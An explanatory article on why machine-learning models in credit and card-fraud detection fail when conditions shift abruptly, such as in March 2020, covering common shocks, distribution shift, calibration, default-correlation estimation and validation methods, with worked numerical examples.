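# Why machine-learning models trained on short histories fail when conditions change: evidence from COVID-19, fraud detection and credit

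## What a short history leaves out, and how a model's errors are measured

Predictive models in finance and medicine turn facts about a case into a probability. A bank enters an applicant's income, debts and payment record and gets an estimate of the chance that the loan goes bad. A card company uses a model to estimate the chance that a thief made each purchase. Machine learning is a set of methods for building such models from past records. Firms that use it often have millions of records covering only a few years, and so few different economic or social conditions. Such records are short-history data. Their narrow coverage matters most when conditions change abruptly, as they did in March 2020, when governments shut shops, schools and borders in response to COVID-19.

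A hypothetical lender has ten million loans, all made and either repaid or defaulted on between 2012 and 2019, during a single economic expansion. If 2% of them defaulted, and the loans fail independently of one another, a sample of that size estimates the default rate to within about a hundredth of a percentage point. But that precision applies only to those eight years. None of the loans had to be repaid while unemployment was doubling, and adding another ten million from the same years would not change that. A second lender has only one million loans, but they date from 1990 to 2019 and cover three US recessions. The smaller dataset may well be better for predicting defaults in the next recession, although three recessions is still a small sample.

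A recession is a common shock, meaning that it affects all the records from one period together. A large sample of borrowers averages out individual events such as illness or divorce, but not the effect of the economy they all share.

### Training, random splits and out-of-time tests

Most credit and fraud models come from supervised learning, in which a program works from past cases whose outcomes somebody has already labelled. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence machine learning big data in finance*, from 2021, calls it the most common form of AI and cautions that people make errors when they label. Write $X$ for the inputs (income, debts, years in the job) and $Y$ for the label, say 1 if the borrower defaults within 24 months and 0 if not. The program starts with a formula $f$ that has many adjustable numbers in it, computes a predicted probability $f(x_i)$ for each past loan, and adjusts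 the numbers to make the average penalty small:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big).$$

A common penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. For a predicted default probability of 2%, the penalty is about 3.9 if the borrower defaults and 0.02 if she repays. The average penalty is smallest when the predictions match the frequencies in the file, so a prediction of 2% in effect means that about 2% of similar borrowers defaulted in the years the file covers.

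Developers then need to know how the model does on loans outside its training set. They usually set aside a random fifth of the file, train on the rest and measure the errors on the held-out loans. This catches a model that has merely memorised its training records, but not one that depends on the period, because the test loans come from the same months as the training loans. Ten million loans over 96 months is roughly 104,000 a month, so a random fifth takes about 21,000 loans from March 2016 and leaves about 83,000 from that month in training.

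The underlying assumption is that all records are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. According to *Evaluation for Regression Analyses on Evolving Data Streams* (2025), this assumption can hold within one set of conditions, but records from different conditions violate it. A random split does not expose this violation, hence the criticism, repeated in *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (2024), that such splits can hide change over time.

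An out-of-time test uses records from a later period than the training data. Our lender could train on loans from 2012 to 2015 and test on loans from 2017. The choice of test can change how well a method appears to perform. In *How Magic a Bullet Is Machine Learning for Credit Analysis?*, a study of online lending published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, Wang and Perkins found that machine learning improved default predictions much more on held-out loans from around the same time as the training loans than on loans from later months.

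The 2017 loans are later than the training loans but come from the same economic expansion, so a good result on them is evidence about how the model ages in ordinary conditions. Only a test period that includes a downturn can provide much evidence about how the model would perform in one, and this lender's data include no downturn.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ gives the frequency of every combination of inputs and outcome. Distribution shift is any difference between $P(X,Y)$ in training and $P(X,Y)$ in use. Since

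$$P(X,Y)=P(Y\mid X)\,P(X)=P(X\mid Y)\,P(Y),$$

analysts classify shifts by the factor that moves.

In covariate shift, $P(X)$ changes but $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same. Suppose fraud affects 0.1% of purchases in shops and 0.5% of purchases online, and a lockdown raises the online share from 20% to 60%. The overall fraud rate rises from 0.18% to 0.34%, although the rate for each type of purchase is unchanged. Similarly, a lender that starts advertising to students might receive many more applicants with thin credit files, each as risky as such applicants were before. A model that had $P(Y\mid X)$ right everywhere would still predict correct probabilities, but real models are least accurate where training records were scarce, and covariate shift can cause many of the new cases to fall there.

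Label shift means that $P(Y)$ changes while $P(X\mid Y)$ stays the same. This happens when a criminal gang repeats a familiar attack on a much larger scale, so that frauds rise from 0.1% of purchases to 1%, but fraudulent and honest purchases each look as they did before. In credit, a mild downturn might double the number of defaulters without changing the mix of incomes and histories among defaulters or among those who repay. By Bayes' rule, label shift multiplies the odds for every input by the same factor, which is about ten in the fraud example. A purchase that had a 5% probability of being fraudulent before the attack now has a probability of about 35%. Label shift therefore changes $P(Y\mid X)$ but keeps the cases in the same order of risk.

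Concept shift is the general case, in which $P(Y\mid X)$ changes, possibly up for some inputs and down for others. An expensive laptop sent to an address that the cardholder has never used looked suspicious in 2019; in April 2020 it was often an employee setting up a desk at home. A waiter with five years in the same job and no missed payment was a safe borrower until the restaurants closed. (His recorded default risk may also fall, if the lender lets him postpone payments.)

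Whether a recession counts as concept shift depends partly on the lender's list of inputs. Let $u$ be the unemployment rate. A model without $u$ among its inputs estimates an average,

$$P(Y\mid X)=\sum_u P(Y\mid X,u)\,P(u\mid X),$$

and in a file from one expansion that average covers low values of $u$ only. When $u$ jumps, the relation between $X$ and $Y$ appears to break. A lender that had included $u$ could call the same event covariate shift, on the view that $P(Y\mid X,u)$ had held all along. It would be no better off, because it has no records at the new value of $u$ and its formula there is extrapolation.

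The literature uses terms for drift inconsistently. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution, "virtual drift" for a change in $P(X)$ and "real drift" for a change in $P(Y\mid X)$. Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022), in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, collected the synonyms and found that "concept shift" is used both for a change in $P(Y\mid X)$ and for any sudden change.

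### Abrupt change, gradual drift and label delay

Changes of the same kind can differ in speed. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* marks the start of a change as $d_s$ and its end as $d_e$, and calls $w=d_e-d_s$ the width. An abrupt change has $w=0$. In gradual drift, $w$ is positive and the old and new conditions coexist, with a growing share of records coming from the new ones, as when shops replace their card terminals one by one and thieves move to the web. Researchers also describe recurring changes, such as Christmas shopping, in which earlier conditions return.

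A regime change is abrupt and lasting. Its duration distinguishes it from the odd data that turn up all the time. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (Souza, Reis, Maletzke and colleagues, 2020) excludes one-off outliers and noise from its definition of drift. By that definition, a payment network failure that lasts one day is not drift.

Gradual drift gives a firm time to collect new examples and retrain, but abrupt change does not. Label delay, the time between a prediction and the moment the firm learns the true outcome, makes this worse. For a card purchase, the delay may be some weeks, until the cardholder reads a statement and disputes the charge. For a 24-month default label, it is two years. In March 2020, the newest loans with complete outcomes dated from March 2018, and complete outcomes for loans made that month would not arrive until March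 2022. Missed payments give an earlier but rougher signal. A firm can detect a change in $P(X)$ on the day it happens because this requires only the inputs, but it typically needs labels to detect a change in $P(Y\mid X)$.

Label delay also limits the training window, the past period from which a firm takes its training records. If a lender trains only on loans with complete two-year outcomes, even the most recent of those loans are at least two years old.

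### Ranking, probabilities and alarms

Discrimination here means a model's ability to rank cases from low risk to high, not unfair treatment. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. For example, a model might predict risks of 10% and 4% for two borrowers who defaulted, and 8%, 2% and 1% for three who repaid. The defaulter has the higher predicted risk in five of the six possible pairs of a defaulter and a repayer, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

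Calibration is the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives each of 10,000 loans a 3% chance of default and about 300 default, it is well calibrated for that group. If 600 default, it has understated the risk by half.

A fraud team needs to measure how well its model identifies purchases to stop. Suppose 100 of 100,000 purchases are fraudulent, and the bank's model flags 200 purchases, of which 80 are frauds. Precision is the share of flagged purchases that are frauds, 80 out of 200 or 40%. Recall is the share of frauds that the model flags, 80 out of 100 or 80%. Accuracy, the share of all purchases classified correctly, is nearly useless here because a model that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time.

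Precision also depends on how common fraud is. If the number of frauds halves to 50 and nothing else about them changes, the model flags 40 of them, along with the same 120 or so honest purchases. Recall is still 80%, but precision drops to 25%. A bank that watched only precision might conclude that its model had become worse at detecting fraud, when fraud had just become less common.

A model can similarly do well on ranking but badly on calibration, or the reverse. The invented figures below are for 30,000 loans in three equal groups, and the model and its predictions are the same in both periods.

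| Predicted default rate | Loans | Defaults in the expansion | Defaults in the recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 200 |
| 3% | 10,000 | 300 | 600 |
| 8% | 10,000 | 800 | 1,600 |

The predictions are exactly right in the expansion, but in the recession each is half the true rate, and the lender has 2,400 defaults instead of the 1,200 it expected. AUROC is 0.70 in the expansion and 0.71 in the recession, so a dashboard that tracked only AUROC would not show this error.

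How much this costs the lender depends on how it uses the output. If it lends to the safest third of applicants, it still picks the right people. If it approves anyone with a predicted risk below 5%, it still approves the middle group, whose true rate is now 6%. Interest rates and reserves based on the predicted probabilities will be too low for every group.

A common shock can also change the ranking. Suppose the middle group contains most of the waiters and hotel staff, and its default rate goes to 12% while the riskiest group's goes to 10%. The predicted order is then wrong as well, and doubling every prediction, which would have corrected the table above, no longer works. It therefore matters which measure a study reports. Wang and Perkins treat ordinal ranking and the accuracy of numerical default probabilities as separate results, and a finding on one does not carry over to the other.

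### Warnings about finance before and after March 2020

Concern about short histories in finance predates the pandemic. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) monitors the world financial system for the G20 governments. In a November 2017 report on AI and machine learning, it observed that many models were being trained during a period of low volatility and so might not suggest the best actions in a severe downturn or a financial crisis. It added that in stress tests, where banks estimate their losses in an imagined crisis, users of machine learning might spot risks too late if they lacked long and diverse time series.

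The FSB had no failed models to cite. It reasoned that risk-management tools of this kind were too new to have faced shifting financial conditions, but also thought they might estimate risks earlier and more accurately than existing methods. *FinTech credit a critical review of the empirical literature* (March 2020) also found potential benefits, in this case for access to credit, but cautioned that the effects of the new lending technologies had "yet to be tested through a full financial cycle".

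In November of that year, Gensler and Bailey (2020) examined the risks to the whole financial system in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability*. Gary Gensler, then at MIT, later chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The paper argues that broad adoption of deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) may over time make finance more uniform and more interconnected, and that rules written for older methods are likely to fall short. Vereckey, in *This 2020 paper details SEC chair's concerns about AI and finance*, reports that Gensler and Bailey expected models built on the same data sets to produce highly correlated predictions. If that is right, lenders whose models were all trained on the same calm decade would tend to underestimate their losses in the same month. This too is a warning about what might happen, and the paper's abstract presents it as one.

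More history may not fully solve the problem. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) argue that financial crises are difficult for machine learning because they are both infrequent and unique. A lender can address the infrequency by collecting data over more decades. But if each crisis is unique, recessions do not recur in the way that Christmas shopping does, and data covering three of them may still be a poor guide to the fourth.

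## Theory: why more records do not replace more years

Loans that share an economy do not fail independently of one another, and a short calculation gives the size of the resulting error.

### The error in an average default rate

Let $y_{it}$ equal 1 if borrower $i$ defaults in year $t$ and 0 if not, and split it into an individual part, a common shock and noise:

$$y_{it}=m(x_{it})+u_t+e_{it}.$$

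The individual part $m(x_{it})$ is the risk of a borrower with inputs $x_{it}$ in an average year. The common shock $u_t$ raises or lowers every borrower's risk in year $t$. Unemployment is one source of this shock, and *Aggregate shocks in cross-sectional data*, an explainer for economists, lists prices, preferences, technologies, information and institutions as other usual sources. The noise $e_{it}$ is whatever affects one borrower alone.

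Suppose the lender makes $N$ loans a year for $T$ years to an unchanging mix of borrowers, so that $m$ averages out to the long-run default rate $\mu$. The average over the whole file is then

$$\bar y=\mu+\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}u_t+\frac{1}{NT}\sum_{t}\sum_{i}e_{it}.$$

The noise enters as an average of $NT$ numbers, but the shocks enter as an average of only $T$, however many loans there are. If the shocks are independent from year to year, with standard deviation $\sigma_u$, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma_e$, the variance of the estimated average is

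$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar y)=\frac{\sigma_u^2}{T}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{NT}.$$

If the default rate is 4%, $\sigma_e$ is about 20 percentage points ($\sqrt{0.04\times0.96}$). We assume $\sigma_u$ is 1 point. The errors below are standard errors in percentage points.

| Loans a year | Years | Error from common shocks | Error from noise | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
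| 1 million | 5 | 0.45 | 0.009 | 0.45 |
| 100 million | 5 | 0.45 | 0.0009 | 0.45 |
| 1 million | 20 | 0.22 | 0.004 | 0.22 |

Raising $N$ from one million to 100 million has no visible effect on the total standard error, while going from five years of data to 20 halves it. Above about 380 loans a year, the common shock adds more to the error than the noise from individual loans does. A lender with five million loans from five years can therefore estimate its long-run default rate only as precisely as it could from 1,920 loans whose defaults were independent. An analyst who ignored the common shock would report a standard error of 0.009 points, about a fiftieth of the true one.

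The dependence that causes this is very weak. In the example, the correlation between the defaults of any two borrowers in the same year is less than 0.003. That is too small to notice by looking at pairs of borrowers, but it matters because every pair has it.

Twenty calendar years may also carry less information than 20 independent ones. Recessions and booms last, so a bad year tends to follow a bad year. If shocks one year apart have a correlation of 0.5, those two years apart 0.25 and so on, the five-year error rises from 0.45 to 0.67 points. Five years are then worth about 2.2 independent ones, and 20 years about seven. Splitting five years into 60 months does not produce 60 independent shocks, since March usually resembles February. *Moment estimators for autocorrelated time series and their application to default correlations*, an article in the *Journal of Credit Risk*, reports that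 default-rate series often show this kind of persistence.

A lender usually wants to forecast next year's default rate rather than the long-run average, and next year will have its own shock. If years are independent, the standard error of the forecast is $\sigma_u\sqrt{1+1/T}$, or 1.10 points with five years of data and 1.02 with 20, so more history barely improves the forecast. It mainly helps show how large the shocks can be, and so how much capital the lender should hold against a bad one.

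### The effect of unemployment

One response is to put the economy into the model. Let $z_t$ be the unemployment rate in year $t$, let $b$ be its effect on the default rate, and let $v_t$ be the part of the common shock that unemployment does not explain, with standard deviation $\sigma_v$. If the lender estimates $b$ by fitting a straight line to its yearly default rates, the variance of the estimate is

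$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat b)=\frac{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_e^2/N}{\sum_t(z_t-\bar z)^2}.$$

When $N$ is large, the term in $\sigma_e$ becomes negligible, and the precision depends on the number of years and how much unemployment varied across them. All loans from 2016 share the same national unemployment rate, so even a million of them provide only one point for fitting the line.

Suppose unemployment was 4, 4.25, 4.5, 4.75 and 5% in five calm years, and $\sigma_v$ is 0.5 points. The standard error of $\hat b$ is then 0.63. If each extra point of unemployment really adds 0.5 points to the default rate, the lender has about a one-in-five chance of estimating that unemployment *reduces* defaults. A forecast for 10% unemployment, which is 5.5 points above the calm average, has an error of about 3.5 points, nearly as large as the default rate. If unemployment had been 4, 5, 6, 8 and 10% instead, the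 same number of loans over the same number of years would have given a standard error of 0.10.

Local data can help. A lender with customers in 50 US states has 250 state-years of data after five years, and unemployment in some states may have risen while the national rate was falling. But the states share national shocks, so this is fewer than 250 independent observations. The local slope may not apply to a national recession, because a worker who loses a job in one depressed state can look for work in another, but this helps little when every state is in recession. The slope may also change over time, as it has in car lending.

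### What one year of data leaves out

Economists studied this problem well before machine learning became common in lending. *Estimation with Aggregate Shocks* (Hahn, Kuersteiner and Mazzocco, 2015) examines what goes wrong when a researcher has a large cross-section, meaning many households or firms observed at one time, and the same shock affects all of them.

In their simplest example, households divide their income between a safe asset with return $r$ and a risky one. Household $i$ earns $\nu_t+\epsilon_{it}$ on the risky asset, where the common shock $\nu_t$ has mean $\mu$ (here an average return) and variance $\sigma_\nu^2$, and the household's own luck $\epsilon_{it}$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma_\epsilon^2$. The best share of income to put at risk is

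$$\frac{\mu-r}{\delta\,(\sigma_\nu^2+\sigma_\epsilon^2)},$$

where $\delta$ measures the household's dislike of risk. The researcher sees the share and wants to work out $\delta$.

With data from one year, the average return across households approaches that year's $\nu_t$, not $\mu$, as the number of households grows. The variance of returns across households approaches $\sigma_\epsilon^2$, because they all drew the same $\nu_t$. A researcher who puts these two figures into the formula gets an estimate of risk aversion that, averaged over possible years, is too high by a factor of $(\sigma_\nu^2+\sigma_\epsilon^2)/\sigma_\epsilon^2$, which is two if the variances are equal. The households were cautious because a bad year could hit them all, but the researcher attributes this caution to greater risk aversion. In simulations of a larger model of education and work, Hahn and colleagues found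 that ignoring common shocks made estimated risk aversion five to six times its true value.

A standard precaution is to give each year its own adjustable constant, which economists call a time dummy. Hahn and colleagues show that this generally does not solve the problem, although dummies in the right places are enough when estimating firms' production functions. In forecasting, there is also no dummy for 2020 in a file that ends in 2019. Hahn and colleagues propose combining the cross-section with a long series of aggregate variables, and their simulations support this when the series is long enough. Hahn, Kuersteiner and Mazzocco (2024) later supplied the large-sample theory for such combinations in *Central Limit Theory for Combined Cross Section and Time Series*.

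In credit, a single year of data does not show how strongly borrowers tend to default together. If $d$ of $n$ firms default in a year, the share of pairs in which both default is $d(d-1)/n(n-1)$, and the share expected if defaults were independent is $(d/n)^2$. Gagliardini and Gouriéroux (2003), in *Migration Correlation*, show that the correlation calculated by comparing these shares always equals $-1/(n-1)$. With 1,000 firms, it is about $-0.001$ whether 30 or 300 of them default. It contains no information about the true correlation, and adding firms only moves it closer to zero.

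More records from the same year do not replace more years because each year contains only one draw of the common shock, and one draw is not enough to estimate a variance. Gagliardini and Gouriéroux mention that the French central bank followed about 130,000 firms, while rating histories generally covered only 15 to 20 years. The sample size for estimating the shock's variance is therefore closer to 20 than to 130,000.

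### Default correlations from short histories

How badly do 15 or 20 years measure the common shock? The usual model supposes that borrower $i$ has a financial strength

$$Y_i=\sqrt{\rho}\,X+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,E_i$$

and defaults when $Y_i$ falls below a threshold. $X$ is a factor that all borrowers share in a given year, $E_i$ belongs to the borrower alone, and both follow a standard normal distribution. The parameter $\rho$ is the asset correlation. With $\rho=0$ and many borrowers the default rate would hardly change from year to year, and a higher $\rho$ makes it swing more. International rules for bank capital use the same model.

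Gordy and Heitfield (2010), in *Small-Sample Estimation of Models of Portfolio Credit Risk*, tested the common methods of estimating this model and found large biases at realistic sample sizes. Düllmann and Scheule (2003), in *Asset Correlation of German Corporate Obligors*, quote figures from an earlier version of the study, which had circulated since 2000. With 20 years of data and a true asset correlation of 0.09, the average estimate was about 0.074 by maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed defaults most probable. Matching the mean and variance of default rates gave 0.07. Düllmann and Scheule repeated the exercise with 1,000 borrowers and found smaller biases, of 0.004 and 0.009. They suspect that the original simulations used fewer borrowers.

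So part of the original bias may have come from having too few borrowers, which more records would fix. The scatter of the estimates is harder to reduce. With 1,000 borrowers and a true value of 0.098, Düllmann and Scheule report a standard error for maximum likelihood of 0.025 with 31 years of data and 0.056 with five years, which is 57% of the true value. Five years was also the minimum history that the capital rules would require of banks.

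We can also check the variance formula against their simulations. The average default rate was 3.55%, which together with an asset correlation of 0.098 implies a $\sigma_u$ of about 2.6 points. For five years and 1,000 borrowers, the formula then gives an error of about 1.2 points in the estimated default rate, close to the simulated error of 1.3. With a million borrowers, it still gives nearly 1.2. Düllmann and Scheule consider the estimate "still rather accurate", and it is accurate compared with the estimate of the asset correlation. But a lender that set its interest rates for defaults of 2.3% when the true rate was 3.6% would probably find the error too large.

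In *Estimating asset correlations from stock prices or default rates*, Düllmann, Küll and Kunisch (2008) used 5,000 borrowers, enough that individual noise mattered little, and varied the number of years. The results below are for a true asset correlation of 25% and a default probability of 1.2%, with 10,000 simulated histories for each length. The typical error is the root mean squared error, which includes both bias and scatter.

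| Years of default rates | Average estimate, maximum likelihood | Typical error | Average estimate, matching mean and variance | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18.8% | 11.5 points | 14.1% | 13.7 points |
| 10 | 21.6% | 7.9 points | 17.5% | 11.4 points |
| 20 | 22.7% | 5.5 points | 20.0% | 9.5 points |
| 40 | 23.3% | 4.0 points | 21.8% | 8.0 points |

Some of the downward bias arises because maximum likelihood measures the variance of the transformed yearly default rates around their own average. That average is calculated from the same years, so it lies closer to them than the true average does. With five years, the estimated variance is on average a fifth too small. Persistence from year to year makes the bias worse.

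A lender therefore expects bad years to be milder than they are. With the true correlation of 25%, the model gives a default rate of 10.3% in the worst year in a hundred. With the average five-year estimate of 14.1% (last pair of columns), it gives 6.8%.

The same simulations show that a short history can give a better estimate than a long one if it contains more independent draws of the common factor. When Düllmann and colleagues estimated the correlation from stock prices, two years of weekly returns on 50 firms gave a typical error of 2.8 points, smaller than the error from 40 years of default rates on 5,000 firms. Two years contain about 104 weekly returns, each with its own draw of the factor. But the simulations assume that each week's shock is independent of the last and comes from the same distribution as the shocks in a crisis. The method also can't be applied to households, because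 they have no share price.

Assumptions can also substitute for data. Gordy and Heitfield found large gains in precision from imposing economically motivated restrictions across rating grades, which in effect pool the grades' information about the common factor. If a restriction is wrong, the added precision is false. More recent methods make better use of scarce defaults. Jakob's *Estimating correlation parameters in credit portfolio models* reports new estimators that often beat older ones in simulations. But the theory in *Composite Likelihood for Stochastic Migration Model with Unobserved Factor* (2021) still requires both the number of borrowers and the number of years to grow without limit.

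A longer history does not always give a better estimate. *Parameter Uncertainty and the Credit Risk of Collateralized Debt Obligations* (Heitfield, 2008), a working draft, arranges 2,000 bonds either as 20 groups of 100 or as five groups of 400, with one common shock per group. For medium-quality bonds, using default records alone, the error in the estimated default probability was 21.5% of the true value with 20 groups and 31.4% with five. When the analyst could also see a good proxy for each surviving firm's financial strength, the five large groups did slightly better, with an error of 8.9% against 10.2%. But a hundred bonds per group is very few by the standards of consumer lending. A lender with a million loans a year has already averaged out the noise from individual borrowers, so it would gain nothing from having more loans in fewer years.

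### Conditions that never varied

All these calculations assume that past and future shocks come from the same distribution, so enough years of data would reveal it. Gagliardini and Gouriéroux point to a case where this fails, in which the common factor is random but keeps a single value throughout the sample. Extra years then help no more than extra firms do.

A similar problem arises with any condition that stayed fixed while the data accumulated. Let $z$ now stand for such a condition, say whether there is a lockdown ($z=1$) or not ($z=0$). As with unemployment, the $P(Y\mid X)$ that a model learns is an average over $z$, and in a file from 2015 to 2019 every record in that average has $z=0$. Those records would be exactly the same whether lockdowns had no effect on fraud or an enormous one, so no algorithm and no amount of data from the period can determine which is true. In the formula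 for the variance of a slope, $\sum_t(z_t-\bar z)^2$ is then zero and the variance is infinite.

For example, a bank might see 10,000 first-time online grocery orders a month on cards held by people over 75, of which thieves place 100. Its model correctly learns a fraud probability of 1%. In a lockdown, honest orders rise to 100,000 while thieves still place 100, so the true probability falls to about 0.1%. The bank's records gave it no reason to suspect that the 1% depended on whether elderly people could go to the shops. A warning would have had to come from elsewhere, perhaps from another country's records or from someone who had thought about why the figure was 1%.

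People's expectations are a condition of this kind. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that statistical relationships estimated under one government policy may not hold under another, because they depend on people's expectations, which change with the policy. Economists call this the Lucas critique. The standard example is the historical tendency for inflation to be high when unemployment was low. If a government tried to lower unemployment by raising inflation, workers and firms would come to expect the inflation, and the old relationship would no longer hold.

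In the formula from Hahn and colleagues' household example, the share of income that a household puts at risk depends on the total variance of the return. If a new government guarantee halved that variance and left the average return unchanged, households would double their risky share, even though their dislike of risk, $\delta$, had not changed. A model trained on their earlier choices would then mispredict the risky share of every household.

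Credit records have the same weakness. In ordinary times, borrowers who miss a payment expect a collections call and a mark on their credit file. If a government then requires lenders to let people postpone payments, some borrowers who could pay may decide to wait. Lucas's argument does not imply that every relationship changes, or show how much one will change. He recommended modeling the preferences and constraints behind people's choices because these should be more stable, but this requires a correct theory of those choices.

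### Reweighting old records

If only the mix of cases has changed, there is an exact correction. Let $p_{\text{old}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{new}}(x)$ be the frequencies of input $x$ in training and in use. Give each training record the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}.$$

Then, for any model $f$ and penalty $\ell$,

$$E_{\text{old}}\big[w(X)\,\ell(f(X),Y)\big]=E_{\text{new}}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big],$$

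because the weight cancels $p_{\text{old}}(x)$ and puts $p_{\text{new}}(x)$ in its place. Statisticians call this importance weighting. A model that minimises the weighted penalty on old records is in effect training on the new mix.

In the earlier example of a lockdown that raises the online share of purchases from 20% to 60%, online records get a weight of $0.6/0.2=3$ and shop records get $0.4/0.8=0.5$. With fraud rates of 0.5% online and 0.1% in shops, the weighted fraud rate in the old file is $0.2\times3\times0.5\%+0.8\times0.5\times0.1\%=0.34\%$, which is the correct figure for the lockdown. The bank can calculate the weights as soon as it sees the new purchases, because it needs no new labels.

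The method has two requirements. The first is overlap, meaning that every kind of case in the new period also occurred in the old one. Otherwise $p_{\text{old}}(x)$ is zero for some cases and their weight is undefined. Cases that occurred only rarely in the old period make estimates less precise. If online purchases had been 1% of the old file instead of 20%, each would need a weight of 60, and by the usual approximation a million weighted records would give only as much precision as about 28,000 unweighted ones. The second requirement is that $P(Y\mid X)$ has not changed, since the weights change how much each old outcome counts but not the outcomes themselves.

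In a recession, it is hard to keep $P(Y\mid X)$ unchanged and also have training data that overlap with the new data. If the lender leaves unemployment out of $X$, $P(Y\mid X)$ probably changes, and if it includes unemployment, the two sets of data do not overlap. Weighting can still correct the part of the error that comes from a changed mix of applicants, but trials on real data are needed to measure how large that part is.

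### A bound with one invisible term

Shai Ben-David and colleagues published a more general result in 2010, in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It limits how wrong a model can be in new conditions. Let $h$ be a classifier, which gives a yes or no for each case, from some family $\mathcal H$ that the developer allows. Write $\varepsilon_{\text{old}}(h)$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{new}}(h)$ for the share of cases it gets wrong in each period. Then

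$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}}(h)\le\varepsilon_{\text{old}}(h)+\tfrac12 d(P_{\text{old}},P_{\text{new}})+\lambda,\qquad \lambda=\min_{h'\in\mathcal H}\big[\varepsilon_{\text{old}}(h')+\varepsilon_{\text{new}}(h')\big].$$

A firm can estimate $\varepsilon_{\text{old}}(h)$ from held-out records. The distance $d$ compares the inputs of the two periods. Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some share of the inputs in each period, and $d$ is twice the largest change in that share across all pairs. A firm can estimate $d$ without labels, so it can do so on the first day of new conditions.

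The last term, $\lambda$, is the combined error of the best single classifier for both periods. It is small if some rule in the family works well both before and after the change. Calculating it requires labels from the new period, so a regime change can increase it unnoticed. Suppose the inputs stay the same but the correct answer reverses for a tenth of cases, as it might for restaurant workers. Any rule is wrong about each of those cases either before or after the change, so $\lambda$ is at least 10%. A classifier with no errors in training would have a measured error of zero and a measured distance of zero, but would get one case in ten wrong after the change.

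More records make the estimates of the two measurable terms more precise but do not change $\lambda$. However, the bound is only an upper limit and may be far above the actual error. It is also based on counting wrong answers, which is a poor measure for rare events, and it does not cover calibration.

### Why random cross-validation misses the problem

Cross-validation is a more thorough version of the random split. The developer divides the records into, say, five random parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set. This uses the data efficiently and gives a sound estimate of the error on new cases if the records are independent.

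Each random part contains about a fifth of the loans from every year. With a common shock, the average default rate in both the training parts and the test part is therefore $\mu+\bar u$ plus noise, where $\bar u$ is the average shock over the years in the file. This shock cancels when the developer compares the two rates. For a million loans a year over five years, the typical gap between predicted and observed default rates in the test part is about 0.02 points. The typical gap for a new year is the forecast error of 1.10 points, about 50 times as large. The gap in the test part stays small if the developer repeats the procedure with different random parts or collects more loans from the same years.

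Cross-validation can also select the wrong model when the test data are chosen at random. Interest rates, product codes and account numbers often indicate roughly when a customer took out a loan, so a flexible model can use them to fit each past year's shock. This improves its score on test data from the same years but does not help it predict next year's shock. Leaving out whole years at a time removes this advantage, because the model must then predict a year it was not trained on. However, this gives only $T$ tests, and if all the years were calm, none of them shows how the model performs in other conditions.

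### Questions that need data

None of these results estimates $\sigma_u$, the persistence of shocks or $\lambda$ in a real market. The value of 1 point for $\sigma_u$ was an assumption, and it could be too high for mortgages in one country and much too low for credit cards in another. Adding the same $u_t$ to every borrower's risk is also a simplification, because a recession hurts some groups more than others and can change their ranking by risk.

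Theory does not settle whether a flexible model will do worse than a simple one in new conditions, either. In the earlier example of five calm years, unemployment stayed between 4 and 5% and the default rate averaged 4%. If unemployment then rises to 10%, a straight line fitted to those years will typically be wrong by about 3.5 points. A decision tree, a flexible method that splits the records into groups and predicts each group's average, predicts the same default rate at 10% unemployment as at 5%. If each point of unemployment really adds 0.5 points to the default rate, the tree predicts about 4.25% when the truth is 6.75%, and its error of 2.5 points is smaller than the line's typical error. If each point adds a full percentage point, the tree is wrong by about 5 points and the line will typically be more accurate. The calm years provide little evidence about which slope is right, because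 the slope estimated from them has a standard error of 0.63.

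## Reports from firms: fraud detection, shopping forecasts and a survey of UK banks in 2020

Some of the earliest evidence on how deployed models performed when conditions changed in March 2020 came from the firms that ran or sold them. Much of it concerns card fraud, where a bank acts on a prediction almost at once but may wait weeks to learn whether the payment was fraudulent.

### How a card-fraud system works

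Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, in *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2017), describe a system modelled on one at a payments company they worked with. When a customer tries to pay, the terminal checks the PIN, the balance and whether the card is active. Simple rules written by investigators then block the most obvious frauds. The real rules are secret, but one might refuse any payment on an unsecured website. The company authorises all other payments, and the statistical analysis starts after authorisation.

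A raw payment record contains little more than the card, the merchant, the amount and the time. The system adds inputs that summarise the cardholder's recent behaviour, such as average weekly spending, the usual number of payments a day and the place of the last purchase. A payment of €900 may be normal for one customer and very odd for another, and a model can distinguish the two cases only if it has these inputs.

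The system then scores the payment using rules that investigators write by hand and a machine-learning model that estimates the probability of fraud from all the inputs together. For example, a rule might give a fraud score of 0.95 to a payment made less than an hour after one on another continent. The riskiest payments become alerts, and investigators phone the cardholders to find out whether each payment was genuine. They can check only a few hundred of the millions of payments made each day, so fraud teams often judge a model by the share of its top 100 alerts that turn out to be fraud. If too many alerts are false, investigators may ignore the rest. Some banks also use the score to refuse payments.

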